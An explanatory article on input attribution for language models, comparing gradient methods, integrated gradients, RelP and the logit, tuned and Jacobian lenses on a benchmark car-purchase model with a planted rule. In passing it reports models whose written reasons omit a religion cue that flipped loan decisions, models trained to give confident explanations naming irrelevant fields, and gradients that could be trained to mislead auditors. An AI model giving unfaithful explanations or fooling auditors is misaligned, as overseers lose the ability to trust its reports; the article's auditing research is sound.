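# Finding out which inputs a language model's decision depends on: gradient attribution, the logit lens, prefilled answers and sampling compared

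## What does it mean for a model to use an input?

Input attribution is the attempt to find out which parts of a prompt a language model's output depends on. This matters when a model makes or recommends a decision. A lender may need to know whether an applicant's religion affected a refusal, and a safety auditor may want to know whether a model behaves differently when logging is off. Researchers study this by taking gradients, decoding the model's intermediate layers, having the model complete an explanation, or collecting its answers to many prompts. These methods measure different things, and comparing them requires a case with a known answer.

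One such case is a model that recommends whether to buy a car. The prompt has ten fields, which describe a white 2016 BMW with 450 horsepower, all-wheel drive, 17 miles per gallon, eight seats and a cloth interior, in used condition, priced at $37,259. The model must output yes or no, and it outputs yes. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) built this model for *Pando*, a benchmark of models with known decision rules. They fine-tuned it (trained an existing model further on a narrow task) to output yes when the condition is Used and no when it is New, so the other nine fields should make no difference.

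### From the prompt to the answer

A tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, before the model processes it. One of the ten fields, such as the price, can therefore take up several tokens. Each token has an embedding, a long vector of numbers learned in training, and these vectors pass through a stack of layers. The car model, a version of Google's Gemma 2 with about two billion parameters, has 26 layers. Within a layer, an attention step moves information between token positions and a feedforward step transforms the vector at each position. Both steps add their result to the vector already there, and this running sum is called the residual stream.

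After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are logits, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. For a yes-or-no decision most of the information sits in the logit difference:

Δ(x) = logit(yes | x) − logit(no | x)

Here x is the prompt and Δ is the logit difference between yes and no. The probability of yes divided by the probability of no equals e^Δ, so a difference of 0 means even odds and a difference of 3 means odds of about 20 to 1 for yes. The logit difference is more informative than the answer alone, because an edit to the prompt can lower Δ from 5 to 1 while the most likely answer remains yes.

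### Use as counterfactual dependence

Work on explaining models often leaves its target undefined. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from three machine-learning conferences and found that only 11% formally defined what an explanation was supposed to achieve. (The classifier was not perfect: on 25 answers that they checked by hand, they agreed with it 88% of the time.)

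For an auditor the natural definition is counterfactual. A model uses a field if changing that field, with the rest of the prompt held fixed, changes the distribution of its outputs. Philosophers have long analysed causation along these lines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* traces the best-known version to David Lewis in 1973, and the basic thought is that c caused e if e would not have occurred without c. In symbols, let x[i→v] be the prompt x with field i set to the value v. The output at x depends on field i if some v exists for which

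P(output | x[i→v]) ≠ P(output | x)

Replace "used" with "new" in the BMW prompt and the answer should switch to no. Replace "white" with "black" and it should stay yes.

Applying the definition requires some choices. Almost any edit to the input changes a neural network's output probabilities slightly, so a practical test needs a threshold. Zhong and colleagues resampled each field 10,000 times with the others fixed and counted the field as relevant if the model's answer changed more than 1% of the time. The range of alternative values also matters. If a rule had a price limit of $40,000, raising the BMW's price to $38,000 would not change the answer, but raising it to $60,000 would. Deleting a field is also a different edit from replacing its value. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a model's responses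 with and without race and gender information and found that the presence of this information alone shifted the average probability of a yes.

A harder problem arises when two fields would each suffice. Suppose the rule outputs yes if the car is used or costs less than $40,000. The BMW meets both conditions. Changing either one alone leaves the answer at yes, so testing one field at a time would show no effect from either, although changing both flips the answer. Philosophers call this overdetermination. A related problem, preemption, in which one cause prevents another from producing the same effect, led Lewis to revise his theory. For a language model, the remedy is to edit fields together as well as one at a time, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten fields have 45 pairs and 1,023 non-empty combinations. Measuring Δ helps somewhat, since it may fall when one of the two conditions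 is removed even if the answer does not change.

### Represented, stated or correlated

Information about a field can be present inside a model without affecting its output. Researchers usually look for such information with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from the model's internal vectors. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses the properties that probes can predict. They trained linear probes for six linguistic properties on BERT, an early language model that predicts words in a sentence. They then erased each property from the final representation by removing every direction the probes could use, and measured how well BERT still predicted words. Erasing fine-grained parts of speech cut accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 56.5%. A probe identified the beginnings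 of phrases with 85.1% accuracy, against 59.3% for always guessing the more common label, but erasing this property left word prediction at 94.2%, slightly above the original 94.0%. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had essentially no correlation with how much erasing the property reduced word-prediction accuracy.

However, Elazar and colleagues erased the phrase boundaries at the end of the network, and they suggest that an earlier part might already have used them. When they masked the words to be predicted, erasing the boundaries did lower accuracy by about a point. So the experiment shows that information can be readable at a given place in the network without being used there, but not that BERT never needs it.

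A model can hold information that doesn't affect its output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a small network that takes three numbers, i, j and k. One hidden unit holds i + j, another holds i + j + k, and another holds k alone, but only the unit with the full sum has a nonzero output weight. A probe can therefore recover i + j perfectly from a unit that has no effect on the output. The car model can mislead in the same way. On the BMW prompt, one of its strongly active internal features was described as "references to the BMW brand and its products", although the brand is not part of the rule.

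A model's stated reasons can leave out an input that affected its decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) searched for inputs that shift decisions without appearing as reasons in the model's written reasoning. In one pair of loan applications with identical finances, adding a single sentence about religious affiliation switched the decision of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Neither response mentioned religion. Both discussed the same debt-to-income ratio, but one treated it as disqualifying and the other as outweighed by the applicant's credit record. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, and it mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. Even a response that dismissed religion as "not a factor" counted as mentioning it.

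A model's explanation can also cite inputs that its decision doesn't depend on. Zhong and colleagues trained some of their models to append a confident explanation that names only irrelevant fields. An explanation is faithful when it names what the output depends on, and fluency is not evidence of faithfulness. Telling a model to ignore an input also doesn't guarantee that it will. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models scored female candidates higher in a Japanese hiring task, where the candidate's name was the main signal of gender. The bias persisted when the prompt told the models to disregard both name and gender.

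The last source of confusion is that a model's answers can correlate with inputs it doesn't use. In real advertisements, used cars tend to be older and cheaper, so the car model's answers would correlate with year and price even though it uses neither. Small samples can also produce such correlations by chance. Another Pando model's rule depended only on fuel economy, yet the guess "yes if the year is 2009 or earlier" fitted eight of ten sampled answers.

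The same issue divides users of Shapley values, which score each feature by its average contribution when added to different sets of the other features. One version sets a feature to a new value regardless of the rest. The other conditions on the observed value, so a feature that the model doesn't use also gets credit if it accompanies one that the model does use. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) gave the two versions their common names, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that they agree only if the features are mutually independent. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) argued that attribution should be based on forced changes. Critics reply that forcing values creates inputs that never occur, such as a new car from 2001 at $5,000, and that the model may behave oddly on them.

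Both sides have a point, but they are answering different questions. The forced change is the right test of what this model's output depends on, and the criticism is a reason to choose believable edits. Choosing them takes some care. Arcuschin and colleagues used a second model to filter out edits that altered more than the intended concept, but a few odd combinations still got through.

### One answer or the whole rule

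Asking what decided a particular answer is a local question, while asking what rule the model follows is a global one. Suppose a model approved used cars under $40,000 and new cars that exceed 30 miles per gallon. Fuel economy would be part of the rule, but the model's approval of the BMW would depend only on condition and price, since no fuel economy value could change the outcome for a used car.

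Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort such claims using Judea Pearl's hierarchy. The lowest level is association (do A and B go together?), the next is intervention (does changing A change B?), and the highest is the counterfactual for a single case (would changing A have changed B here?). Evidence at one level does not establish a claim at the next. A probe that predicts refusals from a layer's activations shows only that refusal can be decoded there. Replacing the activations may show that the layer affects refusal under the conditions tested. To find out what would have prevented a particular failure, we have to ask about that particular prompt, and the answer may not transfer to other prompts.

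Joshi and colleagues regard most counterfactual claims about a model's internals as unverifiable without controlled supervision. Claims about the effects of editing a prompt are easier to verify, because an auditor can run the same model on the edited prompt and record the output.

Even so, an average effect can hide effects on individual decisions. The 3.7-point effect of religion is a net figure, and a field that flipped equally many decisions in each direction would have an average effect of zero. A single flip, however, may be due to chance if the model samples its answers at random, so a local claim about one application needs repeated runs or the underlying probabilities.

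A model's answer depends partly on things that are not in the prompt. The car description contains the word "used", but the rule that gives this word weight was learned in fine-tuning and is stored in the model's parameters. A model can also hold a fact or an objective that no field mentions. Ranking the prompt's tokens cannot reveal it, so hidden facts and objectives have to be tested separately from visible fields.

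### Four methods and the access they need

Gradient attribution computes how strongly the logit difference would respond to a small change in each token's embedding, then adds up these scores for the tokens in a field. It requires the model's weights because the calculation runs backwards through all the layers. The logit lens converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer to logits as if that layer were the last, which gives a ranking of vocabulary words. It requires the activations and the matrix that produces the logits.

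With a prefill, the auditor writes the opening of the model's answer, for example "yes, because", and lets the model continue. This doesn't require access to the weights, but the interface must accept a partly written reply. Sampling only requires sending prompts and reading the outputs, either for many different inputs or repeatedly for one. In a counterfactual edit, which is a form of sampling, the auditor changes one field of the input, samples again and compares the outputs.

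Gradient attribution and the logit lens are white-box methods, which need access to a model's weights or activations, while prefilling and sampling are black-box methods. Outside customers of a commercial model usually have only black-box access, so how much white-box methods add is a practical question as well as a scientific one.

### Why researchers plant rules

Nobody has a list of the true reasons for an ordinary model's decisions, so a method's findings can't be scored against one. Counterfactual edits can check a suspected input, but free text allows endlessly many edits, and the important one may not occur to anyone. Researchers get around this with planted models, called model organisms in the literature. They train a model to follow a rule they chose, then see which methods find it.

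Zhong and colleagues drew random decision trees over one to four of the ten fields and trained each model on 100,000 examples. They kept only models that matched their rule on more than 95% of validation cases. Training prompts used about 1,000 different phrasings, and test prompts used a format not used in training, so that a model could not rely on surface wording. They put the rule in the weights because a method could copy a rule in the prompt. They also controlled whether each model's explanations were faithful, misleading or absent. Otherwise researchers might credit a white-box tool with information that plain prompting would have revealed, an error they call the elicitation confounder.

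This control makes the tests less realistic. The models are small, the fields are explicit, and the rules are far tidier than those behind a real loan decision. Success on them is therefore weak evidence that a tool will work on harder cases. Zhong and colleagues argue that failure is more informative, since a tool that cannot find one labelled field among ten is unlikely to do better in realistic settings. This seems right if planted models are easier in every respect, but they may not be, because narrow fine-tuning could disturb the internal features on which some tools rely. Zhong and colleagues checked this by mixing general-purpose text into the training of some car models, and the tools that had struggled before did not significantly improve.

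## What does a gradient measure?

A gradient measures how fast a function's output changes when its input changes slightly. In gradient attribution, the output is the logit difference Δ and the inputs are the embeddings of the prompt's tokens.

On the BMW prompt, the calculation starts with an ordinary forward pass, which produces Δ. Then comes a backward pass. Starting from Δ, the software applies the chain rule of calculus to one layer at a time, from the last to the first, until it reaches the embeddings. Training uses the same procedure to work out how to adjust the weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the result is one vector g_t for each token t, whose embedding is e_t:

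g_t = ∂Δ / ∂e_t

Each entry of g_t is the rate at which Δ changes with one number in the embedding. Zhong and colleagues reduced this vector to a single score by taking its length (its Euclidean norm), then added up the lengths over the tokens in a field:

score(field) = Σ ‖g_t‖ over all tokens t in the field

A small change δ in the embedding changes Δ by about g_t · δ. Among all changes of a given small size ε, one along g_t moves Δ the most, by about ε‖g_t‖. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a general class of gradient scores. The length of the gradient is therefore a worst-case measure, the most that Δ could move per unit of change in the embedding when the change is small.

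But an auditor usually wants to know what would happen if "used" became "new". That replacement moves the embedding a long way, to one particular point, whereas most points near the embedding of "used" don't correspond to any word. Suppose embeddings had only two dimensions, the gradient at "used" was (3, 4), and replacing "used" with "new" changed the embedding by (4, −3). The score, which is the gradient's length, would be 5, but the predicted effect of the replacement would be 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0.

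If the auditor has a replacement in mind, (e_new − e_used) · g_t estimates its effect. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) describes the same calculation for a model's internal components, where researchers call it attribution patching. This estimate is closer to a counterfactual edit than the gradient's length is, but it still assumes that the slope stays constant from "used" to "new".

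### Gradient times input

The gradient's length is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a token pushed the model toward yes or toward no. The gradients (3, 4) and (−3, −4) both score 5. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives a signed score. For a linear function such as f = 3x₁ − 2x₂, the products add up exactly to the output. At (1, 2) they are 3 and −4, which sum to f = −1. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, describe gradient times input as a reasonable starting point for neural networks because people already read linear models this way. For a token, the score is the dot product e_t · g_t. It estimates how much Δ would fall if the token's embedding were replaced with zeros, so a positive score indicates that the token pushed the model toward yes.

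But neural networks are not linear, so the slope at one point can be a poor guide to the rest of the function. For example, f = min(1, x₁ + x₂) is flat at (1, 1) because the sum, 2, is above the cap of 1. Both gradients are therefore zero, and so is gradient times input, even though the output is 1 and would be 0 if both inputs were 0. Researchers call this problem saturation.

The example is also a case of overdetermination, like the rule that accepts a car if it is used or cheap. Setting either input alone to 0 leaves f at 1, so deleting the inputs one at a time would show no effect, just like the gradient. That agreement would not be evidence that the inputs don't matter.

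Saturation is one reason to take gradients of Δ instead of the probability of yes. When yes and no share all the probability, the slope of P(yes) with respect to Δ is P(yes) × P(no), which is 0.25 at Δ = 0 but only about 0.0066 at Δ = 5. This factor is the same for every token in a prompt, so it doesn't affect their ranking, but it makes scores hard to average across prompts because confident answers would contribute very little.

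### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues deal with saturation by measuring the slope at many points. The user chooses a baseline x′, an input that should carry no information, and follows a straight line from it to the actual input x. The score of input i is its change from the baseline times its average slope along the line:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i] dα

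Here F is the output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For min(1, x₁ + x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), the line between them consists of the points (α, α). The slope with respect to x₁ is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the change in x₁, which is 1, gives x₁ a score of 0.5, and x₂ gets the same score.

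The two scores add up to 1, the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline. This property, called completeness, holds for every function smooth enough to integrate in this way. It can also be used to check the arithmetic, because a computer approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5% of the right total, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend adding steps if the total is off.

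Completeness doesn't reveal how inputs combine. Compare the capped sum, which needs only one of its inputs, with the product x₁ × x₂, which needs both:

| At (1, 1) | min(1, x₁ + x₂) | x₁ × x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of each input | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient times input, each | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0), each | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Output after deleting one input | 1 | 0 |
| Output after deleting both | 0 | 0 |

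Integrated gradients are identical for the rules "used or cheap" and "used and cheap". An auditor who saw only these scores could not tell which rule the model follows, although the two rules treat a cheap new car differently. Deleting one input distinguishes them. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not addressed interactions between inputs.

The scores also depend on the baseline. If the baseline for the capped sum is (0, 1), the output is already 1 before x₁ changes, and both inputs score zero. In the car example, comparing a cheap used car with an expensive new one gives each field half the credit, while comparing it with a cheap new one gives neither field any credit. Each result is correct for its own comparison. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an embedding of all zeros as the baseline. They concede that this isn't a valid input, but justify it by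 saying that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings.

*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that paths other than a straight line from the baseline to the input also preserve completeness, though they may give different scores to two interchangeable inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the straight line because it gives such inputs equal scores. Some of the original uniqueness claims turned out to have counterexamples, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies.

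However, a unique method can give the wrong answer to an auditor's question. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated gradients assign all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number along the whole line from the baseline. A Shapley-style average over the orders in which the inputs could change gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results "somewhat subjective", but it is less subjective under the counterfactual definition. Setting x₂ to zero would cut the output from 1 to 0, so the output depends on x₂, and a score of zero for it is misleading.

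### Relevance propagation and RelP

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output score among the inputs. Each unit passes its share, called its relevance, back to the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions. If a unit computes 2a₁ + a₂, with a₁ = 3 and a₂ = 4, and has 10 points of relevance to pass back, a₁ receives 6 and a₂ receives 4. Repeating this layer by layer brings the relevance back to the embeddings, ideally without changing the total.

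For linear layers, the basic LRP rule is the same as gradient times input. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) showed that this equivalence extends to a whole network if its activation functions consist of straight segments. Basic LRP therefore doesn't solve saturation. A network with only such functions can compute min(1, x₁ + x₂), and both inputs would still score zero at (1, 1). The same paper proposed DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input. The follow-up paper, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), points out that these differences carry information back even where the gradient is zero.

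Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, contain several operations that are not piecewise linear, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs special rules for them. RelP (relevance patching) leaves the forward pass unchanged and applies these rules in the backward pass, mostly by treating some quantities as constants.

The residual stream passes through normalisation steps, which divide it by a measure of its own size. Doubling the vector doesn't change the result, so the slope in the vector's direction is zero, and gradient times input sums to zero over the vector's components. RelP treats the divisor as a constant, which makes the step linear, so relevance propagates through it.

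GELU, a common activation function, multiplies its input x by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on x. At x = 1 the output is 0.84 but the slope is 1.08, so gradient times input assigns 1.08 to the input, which is more than the unit's output. RelP treats the factor as a constant and uses 0.84 instead of the slope. Some models also multiply two signals together in a gate. If the signals are 3 and 4, gradient times input assigns 12 to each, which counts the product twice. RelP halves both values to 6, so they add up to the product.

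Attention gives each position a weighted average of information from other positions, and the weights depend on the tokens. The LRP rule for attention treats these weights as constants, so the scores include the information a token supplies but leave out its influence on where attention goes. If a word mattered mainly because it directed attention to another word, this rule would underrate it. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not use the attention rule in their experiments, but Zhong and colleagues used it, along with the other three rules, in an automated search for better tools.

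With these changes, RelP no longer computes the slope of Δ, so we need evidence that its scores track real effects. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared it with activation patching, in which a researcher copies a component's activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another and records how the output changes. They used 100 pairs of sentences about one person giving something to another, with the names swapped within each pair. In Gemma 2 2B, the same size and family as the car model, the correlation between the scores and the measured effects for the residual stream rose from 0.39 with ordinary gradients to 0.77 with RelP. For the feedforward layers of GPT-2 Large, it rose from 0.006 to 0.956.

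The gains were smaller for attention outputs, where ordinary gradients did slightly better in GPT-2 Small (0.979 against 0.962). In Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, RelP's correlations were only 0.55 to 0.62. The experiments measured the effects of internal components and used one kind of sentence, so they are only indirect evidence for using RelP on prompt fields.

Sundararajan and colleagues object to LRP on principle, because it can give the same input different scores in two networks that compute the same function, which ordinary gradients cannot do. This is a defect for an auditor, since two such networks depend on their inputs in the same way. But ordinary gradients can give the same wrong scores for both networks, so consistency alone does not settle which method to use.

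### Reading one RelP output

Zhong and colleagues published RelP's scores for the BMW prompt. They again took the length of the backward signal at each token and added up the lengths across the field.

| Field | RelP score |
|---|---|
| Condition | 7.85 |
| Price | 6.82 |
| Year | 4.80 |
| Horsepower | 3.74 |
| Interior | 3.08 |
| Fuel economy | 2.09 |
| Seats | 1.99 |
| Drivetrain | 1.78 |
| Brand | 1.62 |
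| Colour | 0.91 |

The rule depends only on condition, which ranks first, so someone who had to name one field would get it right. But condition leads price by only 15% and accounts for less than a quarter of the total. The table has no clear cutoff between relevant and irrelevant fields, so a reader who didn't know the rule could reasonably guess that it used condition and price, or condition, price and year.

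That reader also couldn't tell whether "used" counted for or against buying the car, because the scores have no sign. The price score of 6.82 may be correct, since changing the price may move Δ a little without ever changing the answer, but it doesn't show that price affected the decision.

Price tends to score high even in car models whose rules leave it out, so it makes sense to compare each field's score with its usual one. Zhong and colleagues also supplied scores for ten prompts at a time, with averages. For this one prompt, the next step is to run the model twice more, once with the condition changed to new and once with only the price raised.

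### Long fields and thresholds

Adding up lengths favours fields with many tokens. If a tokenizer splits a price into six tokens that score 1.1 each, the price gets the same total as a condition whose single token scores 6.6. Lengths are never negative, so noise in the individual scores adds up instead of cancelling out. Averaging over the tokens has the opposite problem, because one decisive word in a long field would lose most of its weight.

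Gradients are harder to interpret when a decision depends on a threshold. Suppose a model has learned a smooth version of "approve if the price is under $40,000", with an output of 1 / (1 + e^(p − 40)) for a price of p thousand dollars. At $39,000 the slope is about −0.2, and at $20,000 it is practically zero. The rule uses the price in both cases, but the gradient is large only near the cutoff, and a single slope isn't enough to locate the cutoff. In a real prompt, the gradient is also taken with respect to the embeddings of digits, and slightly changing the embedding of a "3" is not the same as adding a dollar to the price.

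### Choosing what to explain

Gradient scores also depend on the output under study, called the target. The car prompt ends with the words "Purchase Recommendation (yes/no):", which presumably make both "yes" and "no" more likely as the next word. If the target were the logit of "yes" alone, these words could score very high. If the target is instead the difference between the two logits, any effect that raises both equally cancels out, and the scores reflect only what favours one answer over the other.

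Attributions can depend heavily on which output word is chosen as the target, as an example from Liu and colleagues shows. In a prompt about a person's politics, "Columbia" had the strongest influence on a small Llama model's prediction of "liberal", while "the South" had the strongest influence on "conservative". Neither result fully explains the prediction. When a model could continue in many ways, as in a translation or a refusal, it may be unclear which word to choose as the target.

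Their method, Jacobian Scopes, generalises the choice. Let y be the model's final vector, which it multiplies by an output matrix to get the logits. For any direction v in the space of such vectors, the influence of token t is

‖vᵀ J_t‖, where J_t = ∂y / ∂e_t

Semantic Scope takes v to be a word's row in the output matrix, which gives the usual gradient length for that word's logit. Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change to y most alters the whole distribution of next words. Temperature Scope uses the direction of y itself, because the length of y controls how confident the prediction is. Only Semantic Scope requires the user to pick a word.

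Fisher Scope adds little for a yes-or-no decision. If yes and no share all the probability, the Fisher direction is the difference between the two words' rows, so the method ranks the tokens in the same order as the gradient of Δ. It matters more for open-ended text. In deletion tests on ordinary models, it matched or beat integrated gradients. But it is still a local, linear estimate, and Liu and colleagues noticed that tokens at the start of a prompt can score high just because attention tends to concentrate on them.

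### What theory can guarantee

By 2018 there were many attribution methods for image classifiers, and people often judged them by whether the heat maps looked sensible. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed a more basic test, which replaces a trained network's weights with random ones and recomputes the maps. Maps from plain gradients changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals during the backward pass, produced similar maps even with the higher layers randomised, apparently because it mostly traced edges in the image. A method can pass this test and still point to the wrong inputs, because the test only checks whether its scores depend on the weights.

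Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that any method that is both complete and linear can fail to beat random guessing when used to infer a model's behaviour. A method is linear if the scores it gives a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of the scores it gives each model. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, are both complete and linear. The theorem assumes a moderately rich range of possible models, a condition neural networks easily satisfy.

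When a function F has only one input, completeness requires that input's score to equal F(x) − F(x′), where x is the input's value and x′ is the baseline. If F is 0 at x′ and 1 at x, the score is 1 whether F is rising, flat or falling at x. So the score doesn't show what a small change to x would do.

The theorem establishes what can happen across a rich class of models, but not that trained language models are usually among the bad cases. Gradients did improve predictions on the rules that Zhong and colleagues planted. The theorem also doesn't cover gradient lengths, because they don't add up to the change in output. Even so, two functions can have the same slope at "used" and behave completely differently at "new", so no theorem could guarantee that a slope predicts the effect of a distant edit. Developers can also train a model so that its gradients mislead an auditor while its answers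 barely change.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task concretely first, and argue that running the model repeatedly can then outperform complex attribution methods. That seems right for a prompt with ten fields and a clear question about each. It is less obvious for a long document, where any of thousands of words might matter and gradients can suggest which ones to edit.

### Cost and access

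A plain gradient takes one forward and one backward pass, however many tokens the prompt has. With gradients for the model's weights switched off, Liu and colleagues timed an example at 0.069 seconds for the forward pass and 0.027 seconds for the backward pass on a single graphics card. Scoring the tokens with RelP's rules also takes one backward pass, although someone has to choose suitable rules for each architecture. Integrated gradients repeat the calculation at every step along the line, so 300 steps take about 300 times as much computation.

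All of these methods need the model's weights. A customer with only black-box access to a commercial model could at best compute gradients on a similar open model. Those gradients would show which inputs the open model depends on, but the commercial model may depend on different ones.

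## What does the logit lens read?

The logit lens converts an earlier layer's output to logits in the same way the model normally converts the last layer's output. Unlike gradient attribution, it needs only a forward pass.

Let h_{ℓ,t} be the residual stream after layer ℓ at token position t. The reading is

lens(h_{ℓ,t}) = softmax(W_U · norm(h_{ℓ,t}))

Here norm is the model's final normalisation step and W_U is the unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying by W_U takes the dot product of the vector with each row, which gives each token a score. Softmax doesn't change the order of the scores. The user then sorts the tokens by score and looks at the top entries. At the last layer, the reading is the model's actual output.

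Suppose the vectors had only two dimensions and the rows were (1, 0) for "yes", (0, 1) for "no" and (1, 1) for a comma. Without normalisation, a residual stream of (1, 2) halfway through the network would score 1 for "yes", 2 for "no" and 3 for the comma, ranking the comma first. If the later layers add (5, −3), the vector becomes (6, −1), and the scores become 6 for "yes", −1 for "no" and 5 for the comma. "Yes" now ranks first, and the logit difference between "yes" and "no" has risen from −1 to 7.

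*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) traces the logit lens to the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist, who introduced it in 2020. The technique relies on intermediate layers using similar coordinates to the last one. In practice the later layers tend to do so, because each layer adds to the vector it receives, but this is not guaranteed. A network could rotate its vectors at every layer and undo the rotations at the end, which would leave its answers exactly the same but make the intermediate readings meaningless.

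### One position, many words

Zhong and colleagues applied the logit lens to their car models at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers, and recorded the 50 highest-ranked tokens at each layer. The models have 26 layers, so each prompt produces 1,300 entries.

Suppose that "yes" enters the list for the BMW halfway through the network and leads from layer 20 onwards. The auditor would then know only roughly when the answer settles, because the model may have worked it out earlier in a form that the lens cannot decode.

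But the reading doesn't show which field caused the answer. A model that approves all used cars and one that approves all cars under $40,000 would both output yes for the BMW, and their readings could be identical at every layer. By the last position, attention has combined information from all ten fields into one vector, and the lens uses that vector to score every word in the vocabulary, not the parts of the prompt.

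Moving the lens to the word "used" doesn't solve the problem, because the model is predicting the next word there, and the top entries would probably be candidates such as "condition". Zhong and colleagues also tried a version that reported the logits of field names, such as "brand" and "price", at each layer. But "price" could score high simply because the prompt is about a purchase. Neither version reliably beat plain sampling on the planted rules.

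An auditor could instead change "used" to "new" and compare the two sets of readings. The first layer at which they differ would suggest where information about the condition reaches the last position. But the edited prompt's output would already show whether the answer depends on the condition.

### Why early layers read badly

The logit lens relies on a direction meaning the same thing at every layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* calls a change in meaning between layers representational drift, and reports that the logit lens did not produce plausible predictions for two families of open models, BLOOM and GPT-Neo. In the two-dimensional example, if an early layer stored evidence for yes in the second number and evidence for no in the first, a vector of (1, 3) would favour yes, but the lens would score it 1 for yes and 3 for no.

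The tuned lens learns a correction for each layer. It replaces h with A_ℓh + b_ℓ before decoding, where A_ℓ is a matrix and b_ℓ is a fixed vector called the bias. According to the *Tuned Lens* documentation, this allows for representations that the network has rotated, shifted or stretched. Training adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ to minimize the KL divergence between the decoded distribution and the model's final output, which is zero when the two match.

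This makes the tuned lens good at predicting the answer early, but an auditor may care more about the steps before the answer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) compared the lenses on a prompt whose answer, "red", depended on first identifying Mars. They number layers from 0 to 100 by depth. The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards. The logit lens showed "Mars" and then "red" in the upper layers, but only meaningless fragments below layer 58.

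They also found that in the first third of the network, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from the bias, which is the same for every prompt. A sensible-looking word from an early layer may therefore reflect what the model usually outputs rather than anything it has computed about the prompt.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, published their own correction in July 2026. If one number in the residual stream at layer ℓ changes slightly, all the numbers in the final vector may shift. The Jacobian is the matrix of these slopes, with one entry for each pair of numbers. The Jacobian lens averages it over many texts:

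J_ℓ = average of ∂h_{final,t′} / ∂h_{ℓ,t}

The average covers 1,000 text sequences, the positions t in each, and every position t′ from t onwards. The reading is then

J-lens(h_{ℓ,t}) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_{ℓ,t}))

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, this is the ordinary logit lens. In the example of the early layer with swapped coordinates, J_ℓ would swap them back, turning (1, 3) into (3, 1), and "yes" would correctly score higher than "no".

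Leaving normalisation aside, a word's score is the dot product of the activation with the average gradient of that word's logit. This is gradient times input, except that the input is an intermediate activation and the gradient is averaged over other texts. Gurnee and colleagues average because they want an activation's general tendency to make the model produce a word, and the Jacobian for a single prompt mixes that tendency with how the model uses the activation in that prompt. Since t′ includes later positions, the readout can contain words that the model would produce only later in the text, or only if asked.

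Averaging reduces accuracy on any single prompt. The output is still a ranked list of words, so the Jacobian lens doesn't score fields either, even though it is computed from gradients. Computing the matrices takes many backward passes, but only has to be done once per model. Each reading then takes one matrix multiplication per layer.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts that require a known intermediate word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens recovered these words more reliably than the logit lens and the tuned lens on all six sets. It did modestly better than the logit lens on two-step factual questions and substantially better on arithmetic and rhymes. The tuned lens did worst, and it recovered almost nothing on the two sets where the next token was a full stop or a line break. Gurnee and colleagues still describe the logit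 lens as very useful in practice.

None of the lenses produced meaningful readings in roughly the first third of the network. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers lack content that the model could put into words or contain it in a form that the lens fails to decode.

### Readable but unused

The general objection to such readings, which Yang, Zhao and Li (2026) state in *J-Anchor*, is that recovering information from a model's activations doesn't show that the information influences its behaviour. The phrase boundaries in BERT's final representation were an example. A model can also retain information that it no longer outputs. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted from LLMs?*, edited facts out of models and could still recover them from the intermediate layers 38% of the time.

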